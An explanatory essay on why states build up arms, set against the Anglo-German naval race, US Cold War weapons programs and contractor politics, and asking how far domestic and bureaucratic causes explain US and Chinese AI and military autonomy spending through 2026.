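# Domestic and bureaucratic causes of arms buildups, and how far they explain AI investment in the United States and China

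## Three explanations of why states arm

An arms buildup is a sustained rise in a state's military spending or capability, whatever its cause. When two states build up at the same time, people usually call it an arms race, which implies that each state arms because the other does. Political scientists who study war and military power have argued for decades about how often that is true. Some think states arm mainly in response to their rivals. Others think armed services, manufacturers and politicians at home drive most of the buildup, and that they mostly use the foreign rival as a justification. The debate developed around battleships and nuclear missiles, and it now applies to artificial intelligence because the United States and China both invest heavily in AI and many people describe that investment as a race.

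Barry Buzan, a scholar of international relations, sorted the explanations into three models in a 1987 textbook. In the action-reaction model, a state arms because a rival has armed or because it expects the rival to do so. The state can respond with a different kind of weapon, such as air defenses against bombers. The domestic-structure model puts the cause inside the state, in organizations that want to keep their programs, firms that need orders and politicians who need votes. In Buzan's third model, the technological imperative, technology in general keeps advancing and weapons keep going out of date, so even a state that only wants to maintain its military position has to keep buying. This pressure is also called technological momentum.

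The models predict different patterns of arming. If action and reaction dominate, a state's spending should rise and fall with its rival's. If domestic structure dominates, spending should follow contracts and elections and continue even when the rival slows down. If technology dominates, many states should modernize at about the same time, including some with no clear enemy. Political scientists later tested for such patterns statistically in Cold War budgets, but an older case shows more clearly how the models work.

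### The naval race as action and reaction

In 1898 and 1900 the German parliament, the Reichstag, passed navy bills that committed the country to a large battle fleet. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the Imperial Naval Office, designed the bills and planned for a fleet about two-thirds the size of Britain's. Although he did not expect it to defeat the Royal Navy, he reasoned that Britain, with an empire to guard and other rivals to watch, would accept Germany as an equal world power rather than risk the losses such a fleet could inflict.

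In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that one naval yearbook rated as the equal of two or three ordinary ones. Germany adopted the new type. According to the historian Dirk Bönker's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (1914-1918-online, 2015), a German bill of 1906 provided for three large ships a year, and a bill of 1908 raised the rate to four a year for the next four years. In December 1907 the Admiralty, which ran the British navy, planned to slow down, with one dreadnought and one armored cruiser for the coming year. A year later, after the 1908 German bill, it asked for at least six dreadnoughts.

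By 1912 Britain was announcing in advance how it would react to Germany's naval building. According to Hansard's *Navy Estimates, 1912-13*, the official record of the debate, Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, told Parliament in March that Britain had been aiming to build 60 per cent more dreadnoughts than Germany. He set out how many capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) Britain would begin over six years, depending on what Germany did.

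| German ships begun over six years | British ships begun, year by year | British total |
|---|---|---|
| 12, under the existing German law | 4, 3, 4, 3, 4, 3 | 21 |
| 14, if Germany added two | 4, 5, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 25 |
| 15, if Germany added three | 5, 4, 5, 4, 5, 4 | 27 |

Britain would begin two ships for each extra German one, but Churchill declined to make two-to-one the standard for the whole fleet. He wanted the higher ratio for additions because a 60 per cent lead was enough only while Britain's many older battleships were still useful, and each new German ship reduced their value. Britain would also build less if Germany did. Germany was due to begin three ships in 1913 and Britain five. If both countries skipped the year, Churchill said, Germany would save between £6 million and £7 million and Britain would drop its five ships. Bönker, in 1914-1918-online, dismisses the later talk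 of such "naval holidays" as propaganda.

Germany enlarged its program anyway, and Britain's response is an unusually clear case of action and reaction. In July, in the debate Hansard records as *Additional Number of Men and Boys*, Churchill named the new German law as the "direct cause" of a request for more money. The law added three battleships, two of them within his planning period. He raised his figures for the next five years from 3, 4, 3, 4, 3 to 5, 4, 4, 4, 4. This increased the total from 17 ships to 21, adding four British ships for two German ones.

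The model fits some years better than others. Bönker points out that until well after 1906 British planners worried more about France and Russia than about Germany, so the *Dreadnought* was not chiefly an answer to Germany. Many historians of the Royal Navy now play down the German rivalry even for the later years. The model also explains Britain's behavior better than Germany's. It leaves unclear why a land power facing strong armies on two borders started building a battle fleet, and why it persisted once Britain had shown that it would always build more. By the outbreak of war, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers in service or under construction, against Germany's 26.

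### The same fleet as German domestic politics

In a doctoral thesis of 1930, later translated as *Battleship Building and Party Politics in Germany, 1894-1901*, the young German historian Eckart Kehr traced the origins of the fleet to the class politics of the German Empire. Industrialists wanted the fleet because a long building program meant steady orders for steel and ships. The great landowners of the east had little use for a navy. They wanted a high tariff on imported grain, which industrialists disliked because it made bread more expensive for their workers. Landowners would support the ships, industrialists would accept the tariff, and together they would keep the Social Democrats, the growing workers' party, out of power. On this reading, Germany acquired a fleet because it held a governing coalition together, and the coalition was willing to accept the country's diplomatic isolation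 as a result.

Most German historians of Kehr's day believed that foreign policy shaped domestic politics and not the reverse, and his book gained acceptance slowly. Hans-Ulrich Wehler and other West German historians revived it in the 1960s and 1970s, and *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography* now lists it as a "revisionist standard". Volker Berghahn similarly argued in 1971 that the Tirpitz plan was a strategy for managing a crisis at home. The leaders' own writings are good evidence for this. Tirpitz expected the economic gains from sea power to act as a "palliative" against social democracy. Bernhard von Bülow, chancellor from 1900 to 1909, thought that national enthusiasm for the fleet would draw workers away from the socialists and toward the monarchy. When Bülow began to doubt the program, Tirpitz gave two reasons to continue that did not depend on the size of the British navy: Germany had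 already spent too much to stop, and the parties behind the fleet might react unpredictably if the government gave up.

The alliance of industrialists and landowners was looser than Kehr claimed, and domestic politics also held the buildup back. The Reichstag paid for only four of the 36 cruisers that Kaiser Wilhelm II requested in 1895, and for none in the next two years. Later it voted for battleships but resisted the taxes to pay for them, and Germany's national debt doubled between 1900 and 1908.

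Britain had its own internal pressures. Bönker describes naval-industrial interests and mass navy leagues in both countries, with crowds at ship launches and newspapers that followed every new ship. Later in Hansard's *Navy Estimates, 1912-13*, another member congratulates Churchill on accepting, "at least in principle", the standard of two keels to one that Navy League supporters had demanded for years. The two-for-one promise had domestic support before Churchill announced it, although it looks like pure reaction in the table above.

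### Asking for proportions

Buzan treated the models as complementary. Generals and shipbuilders can use a rivalry to argue for spending, and their interests then affect how large the response is and how long it lasts. The useful question is therefore how much of a state's behavior each model explains.

One episode from 1908 shows how these causes can interact. A shipyard in Danzig asked the German government for an early contract on a battleship scheduled for 1909, because it wanted to avoid laying off workers. The British naval attaché in Berlin reported that Germany was building an extra ship. His report fed the suspicion that Germany was secretly speeding up its shipbuilding, which helped set off the British naval scare of 1909. Britain thus treated a contract requested to protect German jobs as a hostile act that required a response.

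Churchill himself tried to separate domestic from foreign causes. In July 1912 he asked Parliament for £990,000 and said that only £35,000 of it, for dockyard wages, had "nothing to do with naval developments at all". That would make the purely domestic share under 4 per cent. But a minister seeking money from a reluctant legislature has reason to emphasise foreign threats, so his figures are weak evidence about causes. He had been more forthcoming in March, when he listed costs that would grow even if no other country changed its plans. They included pay and pensions already promised, and fuel for ships of 70,000 horsepower that were replacing ships of 15,000 to 20,000.

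The fuel bill falls under Buzan's technological imperative. Buzan separated technology from domestic structure because military technology grows out of the technology of industrial society as a whole, even though military laboratories and design offices are domestic organizations with budgets to defend. Better steel and engines come from civilian work as much as from military work, and they would keep coming if every defense ministry closed its laboratories. The knowledge also crosses borders. An existing weapon can become obsolete without a rival moving first or a lobby winning a vote. Churchill told Parliament that a battleship starts to go out of date on the day its designers fix the plans, and that somebody has already planned ships able to destroy it before it is launched. The *Dreadnought*, for example, devalued every older battleship in the world, including Britain's. Brazil soon ordered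 dreadnoughts of its own, although it had no stake in the North Sea.

Still, a government has to decide to pay for an invention, and rival states and domestic lobbies influence that decision. When Buzan and Eric Herring revised the book in 1998, they tried to remove the technological determinism of the 1987 version.

### Rational and suboptimal arming

In 2000, the American political scientist Charles Glaser drew the line between external and internal causes differently from Buzan. Buzan's models concern where the pressure to arm comes from, whereas Glaser asked whether arming was the state's best available policy. He counted as external anything in a state's circumstances that makes arming rational, such as a threatening rival, a new technology that wipes out an existing lead, or a military balance that favors whoever attacks. His internal causes are factors inside a state that lead it to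 choose a worse policy than it could have. The result is suboptimal arming, a buildup that does not serve the state's own security, usually because domestic interests have distorted policy.

Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, distinguished buildups that are a state's best option from those that are not, because he wanted to connect the causes of arms races with their consequences. A state that arms because it has no better option may still end up at war, but its circumstances are to blame. Glaser argued that the danger comes from buildups poorly matched to a state's situation, which reduce its security and make war unnecessarily likely. The distinction also matters for restraint, because a state can give up suboptimal spending without becoming less safe.

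The two schemes explain the British program of 1909 differently. The Admiralty asked for at least six dreadnoughts. David Lloyd George, the finance minister, and Churchill, who then ran the Board of Trade, resisted because they wanted the money for social reform. The Conservative opposition, the Navy League and the arms industry campaigned for more ships under the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait." The prime minister, H. H. Asquith, settled on four ships at once and four more by the following spring if they proved necessary, and Britain built all eight. On Buzan's scheme, domestic structure explains much of why Britain exceeded the Admiralty's minimum, because party competition and industrial lobbying helped to get the extra ships built.

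Under Glaser's scheme, the cause of the buildup depends not on the lobbying but on whether eight ships were a sensible precaution for an island that imported more than half its calories, given what ministers knew about German shipyards at the time. If they were, all eight had an external cause, and the campaigners had pushed the government into doing what it should have done anyway. If six would have protected Britain just as well, the last two were suboptimal. Buzan's question is easier to answer because archives show who pushed for what. Glaser's requires a judgment about what the state should have done, and well-informed people can still disagree about that a century later.

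### Three kinds of AI investment

Governments paid for battleships, whose only purpose was war, but there are three kinds of AI spending, and different people decide on each.

Private capital expenditure is what companies spend on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. Executives and investors decide on this spending and expect a profit from it. Civilian government spending includes research grants, subsidies for chip factories, and public computing centers. In China it also includes government guidance funds, which are state-backed funds meant to draw other capital into favored industries. Military spending covers the AI systems that armed forces develop or buy.

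Only military spending is an arms buildup by definition. The other kinds count to the extent that they add to military capability, and they can add a great deal, since an army can use the same chips as a shopping website. China encourages this overlap through its policy of military-civil fusion, under which its civilian economy and armed forces share technology and suppliers. But a chip that could have a military use was not necessarily bought for that reason. A company that builds a data center may well be reacting to a rival, and the rival may be another company in the same country. Glaser's test hardly applies to such a company, because it does not set out to maximize a state's security.

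Anyone who adds the three kinds together and calls the total one side of an arms race therefore assumes that rivalry caused all of it. An analyst needs to estimate the rival-dependent share, the part of a country's AI investment that would not have happened if the other country had posed no challenge. That share could include most of the spending on a military program but almost none of a company's spending on data centers.

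## Military organizations and their budgets

In *Armaments and Arms Control* (1975), the American political scientists Graham Allison and Frederic Morris argued that the armed services' own goals and routines did much to determine which nuclear weapons they asked for. They saw Soviet behavior as one influence among several. In their view, the usual explanation, that American leaders had studied the Soviet threat and bought what would meet it, left much of the detail of the US nuclear arsenal unexplained. They were describing bureaucratic momentum, the tendency of organizations to continue and enlarge existing programs and budgets.

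### How a program keeps growing

A government gives a military service a job, such as bombing distant targets, and the service recruits, trains and promotes people to do it. Twenty or thirty years later, those people run the service. Morton Halperin, a former official of the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), wrote in 1974 that the dominant group in each service has a view of the organization's "essence", the work it exists to do. Officers who have built careers on that work tend to prefer the weapons used for it. They can sincerely believe the country needs a better version of a weapon because they have seen it succeed and know its faults.

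Services also compete with each other for money. An open fight every year would be risky for all of them, so they tend to settle on customary proportions of the defense budget, known as "fair shares". A defense secretary who wants to move money from the navy to the army has to overrule the admirals and then face their allies in the legislature, which makes it easier to give every service something. As a result, when a foreign threat justifies a new program in one service, the others may also get more money for programs that have little to do with the threat.

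Budget officials, for their part, cannot review thousands of programs from scratch each year. They start from last year's figure and argue about the change. Otto Davis, Michael Dempster and Aaron Wildavsky expressed this habit as equations in 1966, and found that simple rules fitted most of the American civilian agencies they examined. In one version, an agency always asks for a fixed percentage more than it last received, and Congress always cuts the request by a fixed percentage:

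B(t) = (1 + r) × (1 − c) × B(t−1)

B(t) is this year's budget, B(t−1) is last year's, r is the percentage increase the agency usually requests, and c is the percentage Congress usually cuts from that request. If a service always asks for 10 percent more than last year's budget and Congress always cuts the request by 5 percent, the budget grows by 4.5 percent each year, since 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045.

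| Year | Request ($ billion) | Budget after the cut ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110.0 | 104.5 |
| 2 | 115.0 | 109.2 |
| 3 | 120.1 | 114.1 |
| 4 | 125.5 | 119.3 |
| 5 | 131.2 | 124.6 |

After five years the service has almost a quarter more money, although Congress cut every request. The formula has no term for a rival, so the numbers in the table would stay the same even if a rival scrapped half its fleet in the third year. Real budgets are less regular, and in wartime r jumps. Steady growth does not prove that momentum is the cause, because the rival's forces may be growing steadily too. But the rule is a useful baseline, since a sudden departure from it must have some other cause.

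The rule also keeps small programs small, because the increase is a percentage of an organization's existing budget. At the same rate, an office with $200 million would have about $249 million after five years.

### The Air Force and the bomber

The US Air Force became a separate service in 1947, after its leaders had argued for years that strategic bombing could decide wars. Bomber generals dominated it for a generation. By the late 1950s they wanted the B-70, which would fly very high at three times the speed of sound. President Eisenhower had doubts because Soviet anti-aircraft missiles were improving and the United States would soon have ballistic missiles that could reach the same targets in about half an hour. In 1959 he cut the B-70 back to a prototype. Robert McNamara, defense secretary under President Kennedy, also declined to build a fleet. The Air Force renamed the plane the RS-70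 and gave it a reconnaissance role, and in 1962 its supporters in the House of Representatives tried to order the administration to spend money on it.

Only two B-70s ever flew. The Air Force was soon planning another bomber, which became the B-1. President Carter canceled its production in 1977, and President Reagan ordered 100 in 1981. Over two decades, Soviet defenses and the arguments for a new manned bomber changed, but the Air Force kept asking for one, much as Allison and Morris would have expected.

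The Air Force may, however, have been right to want a bomber, because a president can recall a bomber after takeoff, unlike a missile, and bombers are useful in conventional wars such as Vietnam. Presidents also refused more than once to build the fleet, so momentum explains the requests better than the purchases. In *The Soviet-American Arms Race* (1976), the British-born strategist Colin Gray treated vested interests as one of several reasons for arming and doubted that any single explanation covered the whole competition.

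### Organizations that resist new weapons

Attachment to an old weapon can also slow a buildup. In 1947 the Air Force canceled a contract with the aircraft maker Convair for a long-range ballistic missile. When it did pay for long-range missiles, it favored the Snark and the Navaho, which flew through the atmosphere like pilotless aircraft. In *Developing the ICBM* (1976), Edmund Beard concluded that the United States could have had an intercontinental ballistic missile considerably earlier if the Air Force had wanted one.

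Early atomic bombs were too heavy for a missile and guidance systems were too inaccurate, so there was a reasonable technical case for waiting. That case weakened after 1952, when hydrogen bomb tests suggested that warheads could be made light enough for a missile and powerful enough to make up for its inaccuracy. Even then, the pressure to build one came from outside the bomber command. Trevor Gardner, a civilian official, set up a committee of scientists under the mathematician John von Neumann, which recommended an urgent missile program in February 1954. The Air Force gave the job to a new office in California under General Bernard Schriever, separate from its ordinary development organization. Eisenhower made the missile a top national priority in 1955.

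By then the Army and the Navy had missile plans of their own, and the Air Force did not want to lose the mission of nuclear attack to them. Within about fifteen years, it went from delaying missiles to asking for far more than the government would buy. In the early 1960s Thomas Power, the head of the bomber command, wanted as many as 10,000 Minuteman missiles. McNamara settled on 1,000.

Military AI could follow the same course. Cheap drones and software could take over some of the work of pilots and ship crews, so the services are likely to be slow to fund them. A separate office with political backing would have to push the technology forward, and it would receive large budgets only once some organization had made the technology one of its own missions.

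### The Pentagon's AI offices

In April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, set up a separate office, a small team that became known as Project Maven. He argued in a memo that the military needed AI to keep its advantages over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". *Artificial Intelligence ‘Arms Dynamics’* (Shkurti Özdemir, 2024) describes Maven's software as processing and interpreting video from drones, which the military was collecting faster than its analysts could watch. The project survived and grew, and by 2025 the Pentagon had raised the ceiling on its main Maven software contract to about $1.3 billion. It helped that the software made existing aircraft more useful and so threatened nobody's mission.

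In 2018 the Pentagon created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to spread AI through all the services, and it requested about $208 million for the center's fiscal 2020 budget. Danielle Tarraf and colleagues at RAND, a research organization, reviewed the effort for Congress in 2019 and found that the center lacked the authority and resources to do what the Pentagon expected of it. The services still controlled their own budgets and data. In 2022 the Pentagon merged the center with its data and digital-service offices to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which reported directly to the deputy secretary. In 2025 the Pentagon moved that office down a level, under the official in charge of research and engineering.

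The Pentagon's published requests for AI changed little at first, from $927 million for fiscal 2020 to $841 million for 2021 and $874 million for 2022, while its leaders regularly described AI as decisive for competition with China. The request rose to $1.8 billion for fiscal 2024 and stayed there for 2025. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon gave autonomy its own budget category for the first time and asked for $13.4 billion, most of it for uncrewed aircraft. Some of that increase is relabeling, since many of the aircraft programs already existed.

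Replicator, announced in August 2023, was an attempt to bypass the services' usual procedures. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, promised thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, citing China's greater numbers of ships, missiles and people. The Pentagon planned to spend about $1 billion over two years. By the August 2025 deadline, it had fielded only hundreds of systems. An unsigned item from Puresource News attributes the failure to uneven funding, technical faults and the lack of a permanent home in the Pentagon. This is weak evidence, though an organizational theorist would look first for the lack of a permanent home.

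### The $54.6 billion request

In late 2025 the Pentagon folded Replicator into a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which tests drones and the software that coordinates them. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) gives the office's budget for fiscal 2026 as $225.9 million. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion. At the 4.5 percent annual growth in the table above, the budget would have taken about 125 years to reach that figure.

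The increase in the Pentagon's request for autonomy was apparently the largest one-year increase for any defense program or office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The request, about $54 billion, also exceeded the $52.8 billion requested for the entire Marine Corps, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare*. Other AI work remained modest. DefenseScoop reports a total of $58.5 billion for AI and for the networks meant to connect the services' sensors and weapons, which leaves less than $5 billion for everything other than autonomy.

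Bureaucratic momentum cannot produce a request like this. However, the Pentagon put only $1 billion of it in the base budget, which Congress renews every year. The other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority of the Senate pass certain budget measures outside the annual defense bill. Jules Hurst, the acting budget chief, told reporters that reconciliation suited one-time increases and fast-changing technology, and gave the Pentagon more time to spend the money. Keeping the money outside the base budget also meant that the Army, Navy and Air Force did not have to give up any of their usual shares to pay for DAWG, an advantage Hurst did not mention.

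But money outside the base budget is easy to lose. None of the spending bills in Congress counted the reconciliation funds, and Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 spending plans* (2026) puts DAWG at the top of its list of losses. House members kept the $1 billion (House Appropriations Committee, *FY27 Defense Subcommittee Bill Summary*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still asking for $50 billion in October (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). In late November Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defense spending subcommittee, said Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*).

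If the House figure becomes law, DAWG will have more than four times its 2026 budget but less than 2 percent of what the Pentagon requested. Until Congress passes an annual spending bill, the Pentagon operates under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that generally holds spending at last year's level and blocks new programs. This is equivalent to setting both r and c to zero in the budget formula. More than 150 new military programs faced delays in October because of a continuing resolution, according to the news digest *Media Monitor* (2026).

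Established weapons fared better when the Pentagon tried the same procedure. In fiscal 2026 the Navy had planned to pay for additional destroyers and a second Virginia-class submarine through reconciliation. Members of Congress objected and put more money for both into the annual budget than the Pentagon had requested there, according to the Congressional Research Service. A year later they did not do the same for the drone office. This is good evidence of momentum in Congress as well as in the services, although shipyard jobs probably also played a part. Congress does not protect every old program, however. *FY2027 Defense Budget* (Gettinger 2026) reports that House appropriators proposed $3.2 billion less than the Pentagon wanted for a selection of major weapons in fiscal 2027.

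The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that progress on drones, munitions and shipbuilding depends on "steady, predictable, and consistent funding increases" rather than one-time money. Manufacturers will not expand factories for a single year's orders, and reconciliation funds do not continue under a stopgap law. The Pentagon had also committed only half of the previous round of reconciliation funds almost a year after Congress passed it. These are practical arguments for treating something close to the incremental rule as good policy.

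In June 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, suggested that the department would consider cutting expensive conventional systems to protect funding for drones if reconciliation failed (Smith 2026, *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*). Actual cuts would have been strong evidence against the momentum explanation, but his suggestion is much weaker evidence because he made it while Congress was still deciding on the money.

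The Pentagon and the Senate have also tried to give autonomous weapons a permanent organization, which Replicator lacked. In the spring the Pentagon planned a standing command for them. Lawyers argued in Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026) that this meant a lasting source of military requirements and "sustained demand" for contractors. In June a Senate committee went further and proposed a command led by a four-star general. That command would later hand the job of building uncrewed forces to the services. Staff members told Defense One (2026) that Ukraine's separate drone force had partly inspired the idea. The bill would permit but not require the new command (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*). In September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, but Myers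 (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*, found that its initial funding depended on the same reconciliation bill.

The officials who explained the 2027 request talked less about China than Hicks had. Hurst told reporters that drone warfare was "rapidly reshaping the modern battlefield" (DefenseScoop, 2026). So the largest American request for military autonomy came from political appointees impressed by recent wars, and the standing budget system has so far reduced it to a small fraction of the amount requested. A permanent command could change that, because its officers would have a mission, careers that depended on it and an annual budget to defend, as bomber officers had after 1947.

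### Chinese doctrine and the organizations behind it

Leaders of China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), describe its modernization in three stages: mechanization, which adds machines; "informatization", which adds networks and data; and "intelligentization", which adds AI and other emerging technologies. According to Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, PLA strategists think that the side with better information wins, and that the way to defeat a modern force is to paralyze it by striking its sensors, communications and command posts. They want AI to find those weak points and speed up the strike. The doctrine is partly a response to American methods, including the Pentagon's Third Offset Strategy of 2014.

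Several Chinese military organizations gain from a theory of war that puts information first. Xi Jinping's reforms of 2015 and 2016 reduced the ground army's dominance and created a Strategic Support Force for space, cyber and electronic warfare. In 2024 he dissolved it and gave its work to separate forces, one of them solely for information support. Officers in such units have an obvious stake in the theory. So do military research bodies such as the Academy of Military Science, which helps write PLA doctrine and has research centers for AI and unmanned systems. Their position resembles that of the bomber generals, but having an interest doesn't show that they acted on it. Outsiders have nothing like the congressional testimony and declassified memos that let Beard show how Air Force officers acted on theirs.

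China's announced defense spending rose by 7.2 percent each year from 2023 to 2025. This looks like incremental budgeting, with officials adding a fixed percentage each year, but the party leadership sets the total and may be keeping it in line with its plans for the economy. The announced figure probably omits some military spending, and it does not show how much goes to AI.

### What the procurement notices contain

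The best public evidence on Chinese military AI comes from notices in which the PLA requests bids or announces contract winners. For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology collected 2,857 award notices for AI-related work from 2023 and 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and language models, and checked a sample by hand. They also looked up the founding dates, locations and ownership of the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts.

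Long-standing suppliers won the most valuable contracts. Eleven of the top fifteen winners were state-owned companies or research institutions with established defense ties. The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation won 90 contracts, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92. Seven universities with close military links, known as the Seven Sons of National Defense, together won 114. The average contract for a state-owned company was worth $747,340, more than four times the average for a private supplier or a research institution. Research institutes within the state-owned companies won contracts worth $132.9 million, over half of those companies' total.

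One of these institutes, in Nanjing, describes itself as China's first for automating military command. It won a $5.1 million contract for a system to gather and use large amounts of data, which is close to its founding purpose. McFaul and colleagues counted a wide range of goods as AI-related, including virtual reality, logistics systems and data processing. Some of what they found may therefore be existing work under a newer name, as one would expect from organizations that want to keep their programs.

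Newer companies also did well. Firms that do not report state ownership, two-thirds of them founded after 2010, made up 243 of the 338 repeat winners and took 764 contracts, more than either state companies or research institutions. They won 61 percent of the contracts they bid for, against 63 percent for state companies, though this comparison is unreliable because each notice lists only the three most competitive bids. Private firms also did better than state-owned ones in PLA purchases of tools based on DeepSeek, a Chinese family of language models, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*.

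Probasco and colleagues say the PLA turned to outsiders because China's defense conglomerates have long struggled to develop the technology that the doctrine requires. They examined more than 9,000 PLA requests for bids from the same two years. Many were for technology to detect American ships and submarines or to counter American satellites, which fits an action-reaction explanation. Others had domestic purposes, such as surveillance of people and protection of military sites. The PLA also hopes that software that advises commanders will make up for perceived weaknesses among its officers. This organizational motive is unusual because those officers are unlikely to have lobbied for the software.

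There is no clear Chinese counterpart to the Air Force's resistance to missiles, though officers may be resisting AI without leaving a public trace. Party leaders have removed more than 100 senior officers in recent years, many in connection with procurement corruption, which must have disrupted the networks through which services and suppliers protect their programs. PLA procurement notices for DeepSeek tools still became more frequent during 2025. This suggests that orders from the top matter more to Chinese military AI than the momentum of the organizations below, although many small software purchases are very different from a major weapons program.

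This evidence is limited. The 2,090 award notices that gave a value totaled $535.5 million over two years, in a country whose military spending is several hundred billion dollars a year. McFaul and colleagues had no classified contracts and were missing a set of notices from early 2023, so they could compare only May to December of each year. Between those two periods, the number of notices rose about 20 percent, from 1,039 to 1,249. Two eight-month periods are too little data to distinguish steady momentum from a deliberate surge.

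The requests for bids are also skewed. The PLA published them largely to attract companies it had not worked with before, and many were for small projects lasting three to six months. Probasco and colleagues found none for major weapons systems, the programs that services usually fight over hardest. The documents have since disappeared from the internet, so other researchers cannot easily check the findings. Later claims are even harder to verify. In 2025, an analyst who had read several hundred PLA tenders reported that the military was turning to contractors with purely Chinese hardware, but Reuters could not independently confirm this.

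## Contractors and AI companies that seek government spending

Arms manufacturers have their own reason to want large defense budgets, because a factory needs a new order when its current one runs out, whatever a rival country is doing. James Kurth, a political scientist at Swarthmore College, thought this explained a good deal of American weapons buying. In *The Political Economy of Weapons Procurement* (1972), he called the pattern the follow-on imperative. A new weapons contract tends to go to a production line whose current contract is ending, and the new weapon tends to resemble the old one.

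### Nine production lines

Kurth took his evidence to Congress in September 1977, and his testimony appears in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Defense Industrial Base* (1977). He looked at the main military aircraft, missiles and spacecraft that the US government bought from 1960 to 1977. Seven companies made them on nine production lines, since Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas had two each. Kurth noted when each contract began and ended, and found that a line that finished one big contract usually started another within about a year. These are some of his matches, with his dates:

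| Production line | Contract that ended | Contract that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Vought | F-8 fighter, 1966 | A-7 attack aircraft, in production from 1966 |
| Boeing | Minuteman missile, 1968 | Minuteman III, in production from 1968 |
| Lockheed Missiles and Space | Polaris missile, 1968 | Poseidon missile, in production from 1968 |
| Lockheed-Georgia | C-141 transport, 1968 | C-5A transport, in production from 1968 |
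| McDonnell | F-4 fighter, 1972 | F-15 fighter, in production from 1973 |
| General Dynamics | F-111 fighter-bomber, 1974 | F-16 fighter, in development from 1974 |

Kurth counted 17 major contracts and said the follow-on imperative could perhaps explain 15 of them. A few of the matches are loose. For example, he treated the B-1 bomber as a follow-on to the B-70, although work on the B-1 began six years after the B-70 ended. Some matches would also have turned up by chance, because with nine production lines, one or another was often about to run out of work.

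Officially, a service identifies a need, invites bids and chooses the most cost-effective design. In Kurth's account, the process starts with a factory that needs work. Senior officers regard a large production line as a national resource, and they have few to choose from, since only three of the nine were likely to compete for a large bomber. The Heritage Foundation's *Maintaining the Superiority of America's Defense Industrial Base* defends this caution about losing lines, because skilled workers who leave a closed line are hard to recruit again and expensive to retrain. If the country will need those skills, a follow-on contract may be its best policy, in which case it would not be suboptimal arming in Glaser's sense.

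Jacques Gansler, who had recently left the Pentagon, offered the committee a simpler explanation. A company that is short of work puts its best people on the next bid and offers a very low price. It wins because it is "lean and hungry", not because officials take pity on it. Kurth replied with three contracts, for the F-111, the C-5A and the Apollo spacecraft. In each case the board that compared the bids had preferred another company, and higher officials overruled it. Kurth said Lockheed got the C-5A because it needed the contract. These cases are his best evidence, but there are only three because the government kept other boards' choices secret. Gansler also cited a counterexample, a Navy helicopter that the Pentagon had just bought from a company with a busy production line, although a rival bidder, Vertol, badly needed the work.

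A more serious problem is that a pattern in who gets contracts does not show why anyone wanted the weapons. Lockheed built Polaris, then Poseidon, then Trident. The United States had a good strategic reason to want missiles on submarines, which are hard to find and destroy, and Lockheed was the obvious company to build them. Kurth's table would look the same if strategy had decided everything except which company got the contract. He admitted to the committee that Trident could be defended on national interest alone. Kurth (1984) went further in *Why We Buy The Weapons We Do*, conceding that his theory did not easily fit the decision to put several independently aimed warheads on each missile. He concluded that no single theory explained weapons procurement.

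Kurth had built his table knowing how the contracts turned out, so his forecasts are a fairer test. In 1977 he named four production lines that were about to run out of work. He expected Boeing to get either a new land-based missile or the cruise missile, and in 1980 it won the contract for the air-launched cruise missile. Rockwell had lost the B-1 that summer but got it back under President Reagan. Lockheed-Georgia, which Kurth wanted the government to let shrink, received an order for 50 more C-5s in 1982. Only Vought never won another major aircraft contract. That is a good record, but Reagan's buildup, which followed a sharp worsening of relations with the Soviet Union, gave work to most of the industry.

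### Rescues

Kurth's related claim, the bail-out imperative, is that the government finds work or money for a large contractor in financial danger. He told the Joint Committee on Defense Production that General Dynamics lost so much on a commercial airliner in the early 1960s that it needed the F-111 contract to avoid bankruptcy. A decade later, Lockheed also lost heavily on an airliner and survived because the government guaranteed its bank loans.

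Officials can usually give a strategic reason for a rescue. When the Navy advanced money to Grumman, the maker of the F-14 fighter, members of Congress called it a bailout. According to Time's *Contractors the Navy as Banker*, the Navy's reason was that only the F-14 could carry the Phoenix missile, the only American defense against a new high-altitude Soviet fighter. If that was right, the Navy had to rescue Grumman to get the F-14.

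### The military-industrial complex without a conspiracy

In his 1961 farewell address, President Eisenhower warned of the "conjunction of an immense military establishment and a large arms industry" (quoted in Palley 2024). He thought the country needed both but feared their influence on policy. According to *The Changing Military Industrial Complex*, his term for them, the "military-industrial complex", later widened to mean the vested interests in government and industry that gain from military spending and use foreign threats to justify it.

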